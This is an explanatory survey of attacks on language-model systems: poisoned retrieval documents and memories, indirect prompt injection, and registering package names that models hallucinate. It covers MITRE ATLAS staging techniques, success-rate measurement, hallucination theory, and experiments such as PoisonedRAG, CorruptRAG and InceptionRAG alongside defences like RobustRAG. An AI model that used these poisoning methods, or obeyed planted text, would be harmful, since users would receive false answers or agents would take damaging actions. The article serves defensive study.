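# Staging attacks on language models: poisoned context, induced hallucination and misleading inputs

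## What it means to stage an attack on a language model

Staging an attack on an AI system means preparing and tailoring the attack before carrying it out. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text, so staging an attack on one mostly means arranging what text will reach it. An attacker might post a false article where a company's assistant will find it, add a false note to an assistant's stored memory, or word a question so that the model is likely to answer incorrectly. Some attackers only need to register a software package under a name that models tend to make up. Security testers prepare the same inputs to see how a system responds.

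### Context: one stream of text

A model's context is all the text it receives when it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's message, any documents the software has looked up and any stored memories. The software joins these into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts a likely next token from that sequence, adds it to the end and repeats.

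Nothing in that procedure separates instructions from data. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the problem with attacks on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly built sites ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve it, the model processes that line as more tokens. Developers can lower the risk by training models to give priority to some parts of the context, or by marking other parts as data. David C regards both measures as attempts to add a distinction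 that the underlying technology lacks, and thinks the weakness may never go away entirely.

### One question through a retrieval system

A model's training data ends at some date and includes little of what an organisation keeps in its own files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies this missing information by searching a collection of documents and giving the model the best matches as context. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) cites reports that more than half of enterprises used RAG in 2024, up from 31% the year before.

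Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of planted documents, divide such a system into a document collection, a retriever and a language model. Suppose an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the company gives. The retriever first turns the question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for every document in the collection, usually in advance. It then gives each document a similarity score:

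S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

Q is the question, Tᵢ is the i-th document, and f_Q and f_T are the encoders that turn them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Sim measures how close the two embeddings are, often as the cosine of the angle between them when they are treated as arrows in space. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the current leave policy scores 0.82, a superseded policy 0.79, a staff forum thread 0.74 and the canteen menu 0.11. The retriever keeps the top k documents, so with k set to 3 it drops the menu and puts the other three in the context with the question. The model then answers from those three documents.

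The score measures how closely a text matches the question, regardless of whether the text is true. The superseded policy can therefore be retrieved just as the current one can, and so could a forgery. An attacker's document only has to outscore the text currently ranked last among the top k, so anyone who can add text to the collection can try to get it into the answer. Ward and Harguess distinguish outsiders, who submit documents through public upload forms and other legitimate channels, from insiders, who have direct access to the files. Insiders can skip the reconnaissance that outsiders have to do first. Some insiders mean no harm but upload a compromised document without checking it.

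### Memory, skills and hallucination

Many products now connect a model to tools so that it can run commands, install software or send messages as well as answer. These systems are called agents. They often have persistent memory, which consists of notes that they store and read back in later sessions. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the common design as a database for each user, which the user controls through ordinary conversation, for instance by asking the assistant to remember a preference. This is convenient, but it also means that an attacker may be able to write to the memory by placing text in a web page or email that the agent processes.

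NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* distinguishes several ways an attacker's text can persist. Text in the session history stays active until the session ends. Text in a user's stored memory carries over to later sessions, so a false memory can remain after the page or email that introduced it is gone. Text in a shared document collection can reach many users.

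A skill is a reusable file of instructions that a user loads into an agent, such as a company's procedure for preparing invoices. Its text enters the context as guidance to follow, so whoever writes or alters the file in effect instructs the agent with the user's authority. The user may never have read the file closely.

Hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. A model trained to continue text plausibly will sometimes produce plausible text that is false. For example, a model asked for a library that does an unusual job may give a package name that follows naming conventions but matches no real package. Hallucination induction means choosing or altering an input so that the model hallucinates more often or in a chosen direction.

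### How MITRE defines staging

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. It draws the entries in ATLAS from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as gaining or keeping access to a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics.

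MITRE defines AI Attack Staging as "techniques adversaries use to prepare their attack on the target AI model". Its examples are training a stand-in model, poisoning the target model and crafting data to feed it. MITRE adds that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate.

A company can log the queries that reach its own system, limit their number and look for odd patterns in them, but it cannot see an attacker rehearsing on a downloaded copy of the same model. Nor does the attacker need the company's product to practise, because many products run on the same few commercial models. MITRE notes that an attacker can look for hallucinations through a model's public interface and then turn to applications built on that model. If the attacker has to adjust the attack on the live system, the company can monitor those attempts. David C expects most attackers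 to need some adjustment of this kind, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of it.

ATLAS also grades its techniques by the evidence behind them, on a scale MITRE introduced in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). A technique is *Feasible* if it has worked in a research setting, *Demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and *Realized* if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. The ratings below are as of July 2026 and may change, because MITRE has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

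### Seven techniques in the order of an attack

An attacker who wants to plant a document first finds out which sources the target system searches. MITRE calls this Gather RAG-Indexed Targets. Public documentation or the system's own answers may reveal the sources. An attacker who wants to exploit invented names instead asks models for packages, commands, web addresses or organisations, and notes the ones that don't exist. MITRE calls this Discover LLM Hallucinations. It observes that different models have invented the same names, so a name found through one model may also work against users of another.

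The attacker then writes content or prompts. Retrieval Content Crafting means writing material that users' queries will retrieve and that will influence the people who see the answer. LLM Prompt Crafting means wording prompts to get malicious instructions past a system's defences, and revising them until they work consistently.

In RAG Poisoning, the attacker leaves the material somewhere the system indexes, which need not involve a break-in. In an example from NVIDIA, the application collects comments from a developer forum, so the attacker writes a post and waits for another user to ask about its subject. Publish Hallucinated Entities is the equivalent step for names the model has invented. The attacker creates a real package, website or email address under the invented name, so a user who follows the model's mistake reaches something the attacker controls. When the name belongs to a software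 package, security researchers call the practice slopsquatting.

In the Verify Attack step, the attacker tests the attack through the model's interface or on an offline copy, then carries it out at a time of their choosing. A careful attacker would do this test before planting anything. MITRE considers the step hard to detect because a handful of queries may be enough.

| Technique | Tactic in ATLAS | Maturity, July 2026 |
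|---|---|---|
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
| Discover LLM Hallucinations | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development | Realized |
| RAG Poisoning | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Publish Hallucinated Entities | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |

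Only Verify Attack belongs to the tactic MITRE calls staging. The rest are staging in the ordinary sense, since they prepare an attack, but MITRE classifies them by purpose. It puts RAG Poisoning under Persistence, presumably because a planted document keeps working as long as it stays in the collection. Attackers also don't necessarily follow the order of the tactics in the matrix. Resource Development is second and Discovery tenth, but an attacker has to discover an invented name before registering it.

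MITRE's maturity ratings record the kind of evidence it has for a technique, not how often attackers use the technique or how often it works. Each rating also covers a whole technique, and some techniques are broad. The cases MITRE files under LLM Prompt Crafting include a campaign in which three Chinese AI laboratories wrote large sets of prompts to extract the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude. This real incident has little to do with misleading a model, so a *Realized* rating that rests partly on such cases is weak evidence that attackers have been wording questions to make models hallucinate.

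### Three routes to a false answer or a harmful action

Attacks that use these techniques reach the victim in different ways. In one, the attacker plants false evidence in a document or memory that the system will retrieve. The victim asks an honest question, and the model answers from the false evidence. Because the planted text has to be stored somewhere, a defender can in principle find and delete it.

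An attacker can also work on the wording of the input itself, for example by building a false assumption into a question. This requires some control over what goes to the model, which limits the damage. NVIDIA points out that someone who attacks a system as its user typically affects only their own session, though this is useful for probing. Other people are at risk when the wording is shared, for example in a prompt template that colleagues use. ATLAS does not cover this route well. LLM Prompt Crafting is the nearest of the seven, but its description concerns malicious instructions. Craft Adversarial Data, which does belong to the staging tactic, is a closer match because it covers inputs modified to produce an effect the attacker wants. However, MITRE lists it only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers.

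An attacker can register a package name or web address that a language model is likely to invent, without any contact with the victim's model. The model makes the mistake on its own, with nothing malicious in the context or the question. Filtering the context won't catch this attack, so a check has to come later, when a person or an agent is about to install the package or open the address.

Planted text comes in two forms. A planted falsehood only states something untrue, such as a wrong name for a company's chief executive. Prompt injection gives the model instructions, such as to answer with that name whenever it is asked who the chief executive is. When the instructions arrive through a document, web page or email, security writers call this indirect prompt injection. MITRE rates prompt injection as a whole *Realized* and the indirect form *Demonstrated*. Its RAG Poisoning entry covers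 both falsehoods and instructions, so its rating doesn't indicate which of the two has better evidence behind it.

The difference between planted instructions and planted falsehoods matters for defence. If someone solved the problem David C describes and built a model that never obeyed instructions found in documents, a planted falsehood would still work on it. The model would treat the document as data, as intended, but the data would be wrong. Falsehoods may also be harder to spot. Zou and colleagues argue that injected instructions are less stealthy, and cite earlier studies in which detectors caught them at a very high rate with few false alarms. David C has less faith in filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. But instructions can cause a wider range of harm. A false statement corrupts answers and whatever people or agents do based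 on them, while an instruction can directly tell an agent to send a message, make a payment or delete a file.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most experiments on these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieved a stated goal. Researchers define that goal differently. Zou and colleagues choose a set of questions, each with a target answer the attacker wants, and count the fraction for which the model gives that answer. Another study might count any wrong answer, the retrieval of the planted document, or an action by an agent. Experiments also begin at different stages of the attack. If a retriever picks up a planted document for 60% of the target questions, and the model gives the target answer in 80% of those cases, the whole attack succeeds 48% of the time. An experimenter who pasted the same document straight into the context would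 report 80%.

The number of attempts can matter more than the attack method. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison of two methods for getting models to drop their safety rules. One method got 392 tries at each goal and was scored as successful if any of them worked, while the other got one try. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%. The same formula applies to repeated tries with a planted document or a misleading question.

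A person or program also has to judge whether each trial succeeded, and may get it wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge undercounts successes on one system and overcounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A reader who saw only those figures would wrongly conclude that one system was safer. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success, how many tries the attacker had and who or what judged the trials.

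### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish when a planted input must work or cannot work, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about the retriever and the model. Laboratory experiments can show that a particular document or wording causes a particular error, because the experimenter can run the same question without it. However, experimenters usually give the attacker some access that a real attacker would have to gain, such as a place in the document collection. In large-scale sampling, researchers send models many thousands of requests and count the invented names. This measures how often models invent names, but not how many people would install what the model recommended.

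Tests of defences show how much a filter or a redesign reduces the success of the attacks tested, but a new attack designed to get past the defence may do better. Reports from deployed products are the only direct evidence that an attack works outside the laboratory. Many describe demonstrations by security researchers rather than crimes, and they seldom include the number of failed attempts. Testers who stage these inputs against a working system learn how it responds as currently configured, and the result can become out of date if the model or document collection changes.

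## Theory: when a planted input can work and when it cannot

### Choosing what to plant

An attacker who can add documents to a collection still has to decide what to write in them. Zou and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M target questions and a target answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ, then looks for the set of planted texts Γ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

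(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the original collection, and D ∪ Γ is that collection plus the planted texts. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the k texts the retriever selects for the question, and LLM(…) is the model's answer given those texts as context. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

This problem is very hard to solve directly, and the attacker Zou and colleagues assume can neither read the collection nor query the model. They therefore replace the problem with two conditions on each planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text is among the top k texts retrieved for its question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when the planted text is its only context.

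Suppose k is 5, and the five clean documents closest to a question score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.69. A planted text must score above 0.69 to be retrieved. If it scores 0.75, it takes third place and pushes out the document that scored 0.69, so the model receives four clean documents and one planted one. Only documents close to the question affect this threshold, so adding a million documents on other subjects would leave it at 0.69. A large collection therefore offers no protection in itself.

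The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. A short false statement may supply the answer but resemble the question too little for the retriever to select it. With made-up scores, three candidate texts might compare like this:

| Candidate text | Score | In the top five? | Target answer when alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
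| A copy of the question | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| A false statement in unrelated wording | 0.64 | No | Yes |
| A passage on the question's subject that includes the false statement | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |

Zou and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating a planted text as two parts, one for each condition.

Only the retrieval condition strictly follows from the formula, since a text outside the top k never reaches the model. Zou and colleagues call the generation condition necessary too, but it is more of a rule of thumb. Two planted texts could each fail alone and succeed together, for example if one reports a merger and the other names the merged company's chief executive. A text that succeeds alone could also fail beside four documents that contradict it. Zou and colleagues expect, plausibly but without proof, that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside other texts.

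### Answering from each passage separately

It is hard to prove anything about how a model will weigh one false document against four true ones. RobustRAG, the design that Xiang, Wu and colleagues present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), avoids the problem by never giving the model all the documents at once. The model answers the question separately for each retrieved passage, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. The system then combines the answers.

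The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose that, for a multiple-choice question, seven of eight retrieved passages lead the model to answer A and one leads it to answer B. An attacker gets two planted passages into the top eight, which pushes two clean ones out. In the worst case, both had supported A, which leaves five votes for A and one for B. The planted passages can add two votes for B, but A still wins 5 to 3. With three planted passages, the worst case is a 4–4 tie, so A is no longer guaranteed to win. In general, A is safe if its lead among the remaining clean votes is larger than the number of planted passages. That lead is 4 in the first case and 3 in the second.

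This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system. Xiang and colleagues call such a result certified, as opposed to a test result showing only that a defence survived the attacks someone tried. But computing the certificate requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so an operator can use it to evaluate a system on a test set but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

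Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each separate answer, count each keyword once per answer, drop those with counts below a threshold and have the model write a final answer from the rest. Suppose the threshold is 3 and there is one planted passage. A keyword in three or more clean answers stays, and a keyword in one or none can't reach the threshold. The attacker can only decide whether to keep keywords that appear in exactly two clean answers. If there are two such keywords, four keyword lists are possible, and the researchers can run the model on all four and check each result.

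In the tests, which allowed for one planted passage among ten, the defence mostly lowered ordinary accuracy only a little. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the model Mistral-7B scored 69% with normal retrieval and no attack, 71% with keyword counting, and 62% with a variant that combines the model's predictions token by token. Certified accuracy, the share of questions the system was guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the planted passage contained, was much lower, at 38% for keyword counting. On multiple-choice questions it was 69% to 71%. Long answers lost more quality. With keyword counting, the score for biographies written by Llama-2 fell from 71.8 out of 100 to 62.2. The models date from 2023 and each question set had only 100 questions, so the percentages are dated, but the arithmetic of the vote is the same for any model.

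Separating passages also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two of them, because neither passage alone contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. Their method can put several passages in each group, and groups of three removed the seven-point loss on RealtimeQA. But ten passages make only four groups of this size, so one planted passage corrupts a quarter of the votes.

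The guarantee also requires useful clean passages to outnumber planted ones. When five of ten passages were planted, certified accuracy fell to zero. No way of combining the answers could fix this, because a person with only those passages couldn't tell which half to believe. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later design that also aims at provable robustness, samples groups of three passages and combines their numerical representations instead of their answers. Its default experiment still has a minority of planted texts, at 20% of those retrieved.

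Xiang and colleagues think it is realistic to assume only a few planted passages in web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top-ranked sites. The assumption is weaker for a wiki or support forum where anyone can post. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) added ten documents targeting a single question to a collection of 100,000, and these took an average of 9.9 of the top ten places. A vote among those passages would confirm the attacker's answer. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) also warn that planted documents that support one another can dominate what the retriever returns.

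### A limit on filtering at upload

If voting fails once planted documents fill the top k, the obvious alternative is to stop them from entering the collection. Pathak and Sharma prove a limit on one class of filters that try to do this. These filters examine a batch of new documents before any user has asked about them, using only the documents' embeddings and a fixed set of reference queries. For every such filter:

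recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

Recall is the share of attack batches that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate batches that it flags. A is the distribution of attack batches, and B is the distribution of legitimate batches on a single topic. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that A and B assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

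Suppose a filter can measure only whether the documents in a batch are tightly clustered, which is true of 60% of attack batches and 50% of legitimate ones. The distance between the two distributions is 0.1. A filter that flags every tight batch catches 60% of attacks but blocks half of all legitimate uploads. If the operator tolerates a false-positive rate of only 1%, the bound caps recall at 11%. The filter's actual maximum is 1.2%, which it reaches by flagging one tight batch in fifty.

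The inequality is a standard fact about telling two distributions apart, and it matters here only if the distance between them is small. Pathak and Sharma argue that an attacker can make it small by adjusting how widely the planted documents spread around the question. As evidence, they trained a classifier on thousands of batches. Its AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks bad items above good ones, was 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 4.2% of attacks.

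This evidence is weaker than the theorem. A classifier's failure to separate two distributions doesn't prove that they are close, because a better classifier might succeed. The researchers also placed the legitimate batches used in the comparison in the same thinly covered regions of the embedding space as the attacks. The classifier scored a perfect 1.00 against legitimate batches in their natural positions. How much the bound matters in practice therefore depends on how many real uploads fall in the thinly covered regions, which Pathak and Sharma don't measure.

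They also overstate the result by describing it as covering every filter that acts at upload. A filter that checks a document's claims or its uploader, or that waits for the user's question, uses information outside the theorem's scope. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) study filters that wait for the question in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, and cite observing the question as the way around the bound.

### Why some hallucination is to be expected

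A model can also produce falsehoods with nothing planted in its context, and attackers who register names that models invent rely on this. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) trace part of the problem to the statistics of training. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. An example is what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday.

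In a simple example, the training data has ten statements of this kind, with two facts appearing three times each and four facts appearing once. Alan Turing's method estimates the probability that the next statement will be a fact not seen before as the share of statements that appeared once, here 4 in 10. A model that predicts such text accurately therefore has to give new statements about 40% of its probability. Nothing in the training data separates true new statements from false ones, and far more of the possible statements are false. When the model generates text, close to 40% of its statements of this kind will therefore be false.

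Ten statements are enough to show the idea but far too few for the theorem. In its simplest form the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the training data:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents n. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. For example, weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. The other two terms are usually small. With a million documents, the last one is 0.7 percentage points.

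Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also connected it to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. A model can be used for this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. The rate at which it generates errors is then at least about twice its error rate on the judging task, less some correction terms. If it misjudges 10% of a set of statements that is half valid and half false, at least roughly 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

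For arbitrary facts, their theorem has almost the same form as the earlier one:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Suppose 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5 points. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5 points. A perfectly calibrated model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time.

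Both theorems assume that the training data are all true and the facts never change. Errors in real data should increase hallucination, but Kalai and Vempala allow that other complications, such as documents that contain several related facts, could reduce it.

### Obscure names, recent names and shared names

The theory predicts hallucination only for facts that appear once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that most book and article titles appear many times, in citations, catalogues and authors' CVs, so their bound gives no reason to expect a model to invent titles, except perhaps when it would otherwise cite work published in the last day or so. They suspect that invented references have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

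The same reasoning suggests that models should handle a popular software package well and be less reliable about one that appears in a single forum post. They have even less information about a package released after their training data ends, though the theorems don't cover that case because they assume an unchanging world. Package names also fit the theory imperfectly, because the simplest bound treats all unseen facts as equally likely, while naming conventions make some unseen names much more plausible than others. Neither formula gives a reliable estimate of how often models invent package names.

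The theorems also don't imply that different models will invent the same name. They limit how often a model is wrong but don't specify which wrong answers it gives. To show that their bound can't be much improved, Kalai and Vempala construct a model that spreads its guesses evenly over every unseen statement. If two such models each invented one of the same million unseen names, they would match one time in a million.

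Models also disagreed when Kalai and colleagues asked three of them, in May 2025, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title. One question is weak evidence, however, and MITRE has observed different models inventing the same names. These theorems cannot explain such matches, which may come from shared naming conventions or overlapping training data.

### Abstaining and looking things up

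Both papers accept that a model could avoid hallucinating by admitting that it doesn't know or by looking up the answer, and neither concludes that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This is consistent with their theorem because the system is badly calibrated, so δ is large enough to cancel the bound.

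The theorems therefore apply most directly to base models, which have had only the initial training on large amounts of text. Further training to make these models useful assistants can change their calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both papers reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before this training and worse calibration after it. A deployed assistant could hallucinate much less than the bound suggests.

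Kalai and colleagues reply that developers mostly reward guessing. Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average −0.8 and the model would score better by abstaining. This explains why hallucination persists, but developers could change the scoring.

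They also agree that search reduces hallucination, though models are still rewarded for guessing when a search finds nothing useful. But looking things up also gives an attacker somewhere to plant a false answer. Checking the package registry will expose an invented package name only until an attacker registers it. After that, the lookup succeeds and returns the attacker's package.

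## Laboratory experiments with planted documents and memories

### Five texts among 2.7 million

Alongside their two conditions, Zou and colleagues published an experiment whose design most later work has copied. They used three public question sets, each with its own document collection. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches and has a collection of 2,681,468 texts. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one article, with 5,233,329 texts, and MS-MARCO consists of Bing searches, with 8,841,823. From each set they drew 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and added five planted texts per question. The retriever gave the model the top five texts, so planted texts could fill the context.

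The collection and the model are always off limits to the attacker. In the black-box version, the retriever is too. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can tune each text to raise its similarity score. An attack counted as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the model's output.

With PaLM 2, a Google model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% of those from HotpotQA and 91% of those from MS-MARCO. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna. Across all eight models, the black-box success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97%. The white-box attack, which uses access to the retriever, did not consistently do better. On MS-MARCO with the larger LLaMA-2 model, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 91% for the black-box attack. Zou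 and colleagues suspect that tuning the text for the retriever sometimes damaged its meaning.

The PoisonedRAG paper compares its attack with five others, all of which succeeded less than 70% of the time on Natural Questions. Planting copies of the question worked 3% of the time, although the retriever selected the copies every time. A false passage without the question in it worked 69% of the time, and a planted instruction 62%. On HotpotQA, however, the plain false passage succeeded every time and the instruction 93% of the time, about as often as PoisonedRAG. Most of this difference comes from retrieval. The retriever selected 99% of the plain false passages on HotpotQA but only 48% on Natural Questions. Adding the question to the false passage, as PoisonedRAG does, therefore helps mainly when the passage would otherwise be hard to retrieve.

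The 97% success rate comes from a setup in which the model saw almost nothing except the attacker's text. When Zou and colleagues planted fewer than five texts, or had the system retrieve more than five, clean texts entered the context and the success rate fell. In a separate test, they fixed how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, and the success rate was very high only when more than three were.

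More elaborate systems did somewhat better. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved texts before relying on them, gave the target answer to 77% and 78% of the Natural Questions. An agent that chose its own searches gave it to 72% of them, and to 58% and 52% of the questions in the other two sets. Using a larger collection made almost no difference, as the theory predicts. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rate on Natural Questions was 95%.

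### A single text framed as a correction

An attacker who plants five texts for a question, when the model receives only five, can easily outnumber the texts that support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the clean texts retrieved for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that for most questions, fewer than three of the top five supported the correct answer. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question, so the model receives up to four clean texts beside it.

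To compensate for its isolation, the planted text mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and presents the target answer as the latest information. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG doesn't require. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who can use the system can ask it the question beforehand. The attacker otherwise has only black-box access. One version of the attack uses fixed wording, while the other has a language model rewrite the claim as a fluent passage, which is meant to mislead the system on related questions as well.

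The researchers tested four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) on 100 questions from each of the same three sets. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions, depending on the model, the question set and the version of the attack. PoisonedRAG, limited to one planted text, succeeded on 48% to 83%. The retriever found the planted text at least 97% of the time under both attacks, so the difference must come from how the models used it. CorruptRAG's success rate barely changed when the planted text was one of 30 retrieved texts instead of one of five.

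This result poses a problem for developers because an assistant should often accept corrections. If a company's files contain an old leave policy and a notice announcing the new one, the assistant should follow the notice. A model trained to discount any document that contradicts the others would resist CorruptRAG but would also keep giving out the old policy.

### More correct documents in the collection

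The number of correct documents competing with the planted ones matters a great deal. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which shares its lead author, Baolei Zhang, and several co-authors with CorruptRAG, tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets. The researchers then repeated the attacks on collections expanded with more texts containing the correct answer.

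Seven of the attacks try to make the system give an answer the attacker has chosen. Three others try to make it refuse a particular question, and the remaining three try to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase, such as a company's name. None of the attackers can see inside the language model. In PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, the attacker knows the question in advance. Attackers who rely on a trigger phrase don't know the question, but they have access to the retriever.

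The table gives some of the Natural Questions results for the smaller of the two expansions. The retrieval score is 1 if the retriever selects every planted text and nothing else, and 0 if it selects none of them.

| Attack | Success, original collection | Success, expanded collection | Retrieval score, original | Retrieval score, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
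| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 15% | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Planted instruction, white-box | 97% | 14% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 89% | 14% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Every attack in the table became less successful, largely because the new correct texts were close to the questions in meaning and displaced planted texts from the top results, as the last two columns show. CorruptRAG with fixed wording almost disappeared from the results. Its success rate fell to 14% on Natural Questions and 10% on HotpotQA, which contradicts the benchmark's introduction, where this version is named as one that keeps a high success rate in the expanded collections. The rewritten version did better, at 50% and 47%.

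The attack in PoisonedRAG lost effectiveness in a different way. With the expanded collection, planted texts still made up roughly half of what the retriever selected, but the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. The models apparently received both correct and planted information and usually relied on the correct information.

CorruptRAG also had the advantage of more planted texts per question in the benchmark than in its original test. A single planted text can't reach a retrieval score of 0.86 unless the system retrieves almost nothing else, so the attacker must have planted several.

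The black-box PoisonedRAG attack had a retrieval score of 0.96 on Natural Questions in both the benchmark and the original experiment, but its success rate was 62% in the benchmark and up to 97% in the original. Since retrieval was equally good, the gap has to come from the language model, its instructions or the way the researchers judged the answers. The benchmark used GPT-4o mini as the judge, whereas Zou and colleagues searched the output for the target answer.

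Zhang and colleagues also tried the attacks on other designs. The attacks succeeded less often in conversations of several turns, and much less often against systems that decide for each question whether to search. Agents remained vulnerable, as did systems that retrieve both images and text.

The result from the expanded collections is perhaps the most practical one in this literature for an operator. A fact that appears in twenty company documents is much harder to displace than one that appears in a single memo. But the facts an attacker would most like to change, such as a new supplier's bank details, may well appear in only one document.

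### Two texts that are harmless apart

All of these attacks put the false answer into each planted text. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, divides it between two. In the paper's example, the question is which country won the 2018 football World Cup, and the attacker wants the answer to be Argentina. One planted text states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other states that the same team won the 2016 Olympics and the 2018 World Cup. Neither text states that Argentina won the World Cup, but a model that reads both can deduce it. The experiment shows that two planted texts can each fail alone but succeed together.

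The test was harder for the attacker than the 2024 one in one respect, because the system retrieved ten texts and only two of them were planted. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, InceptionRAG succeeded on 88% of the questions from Natural Questions, 90% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG, also limited to two planted texts, succeeded on 32%, 76% and 51%.

The attacker can't see inside the retriever or the model, but has the advantage of being able to query the system and read its answers. Each planted text ends with a phrase that makes it sound authoritative or pushes the model to complete the deduction. If the standard phrases don't work on a question, the attacker tries others, up to a total of 25 queries per question. During these trials, the attacker sends the planted texts along with the question to simulate retrieval, and puts only the final version into the collection.

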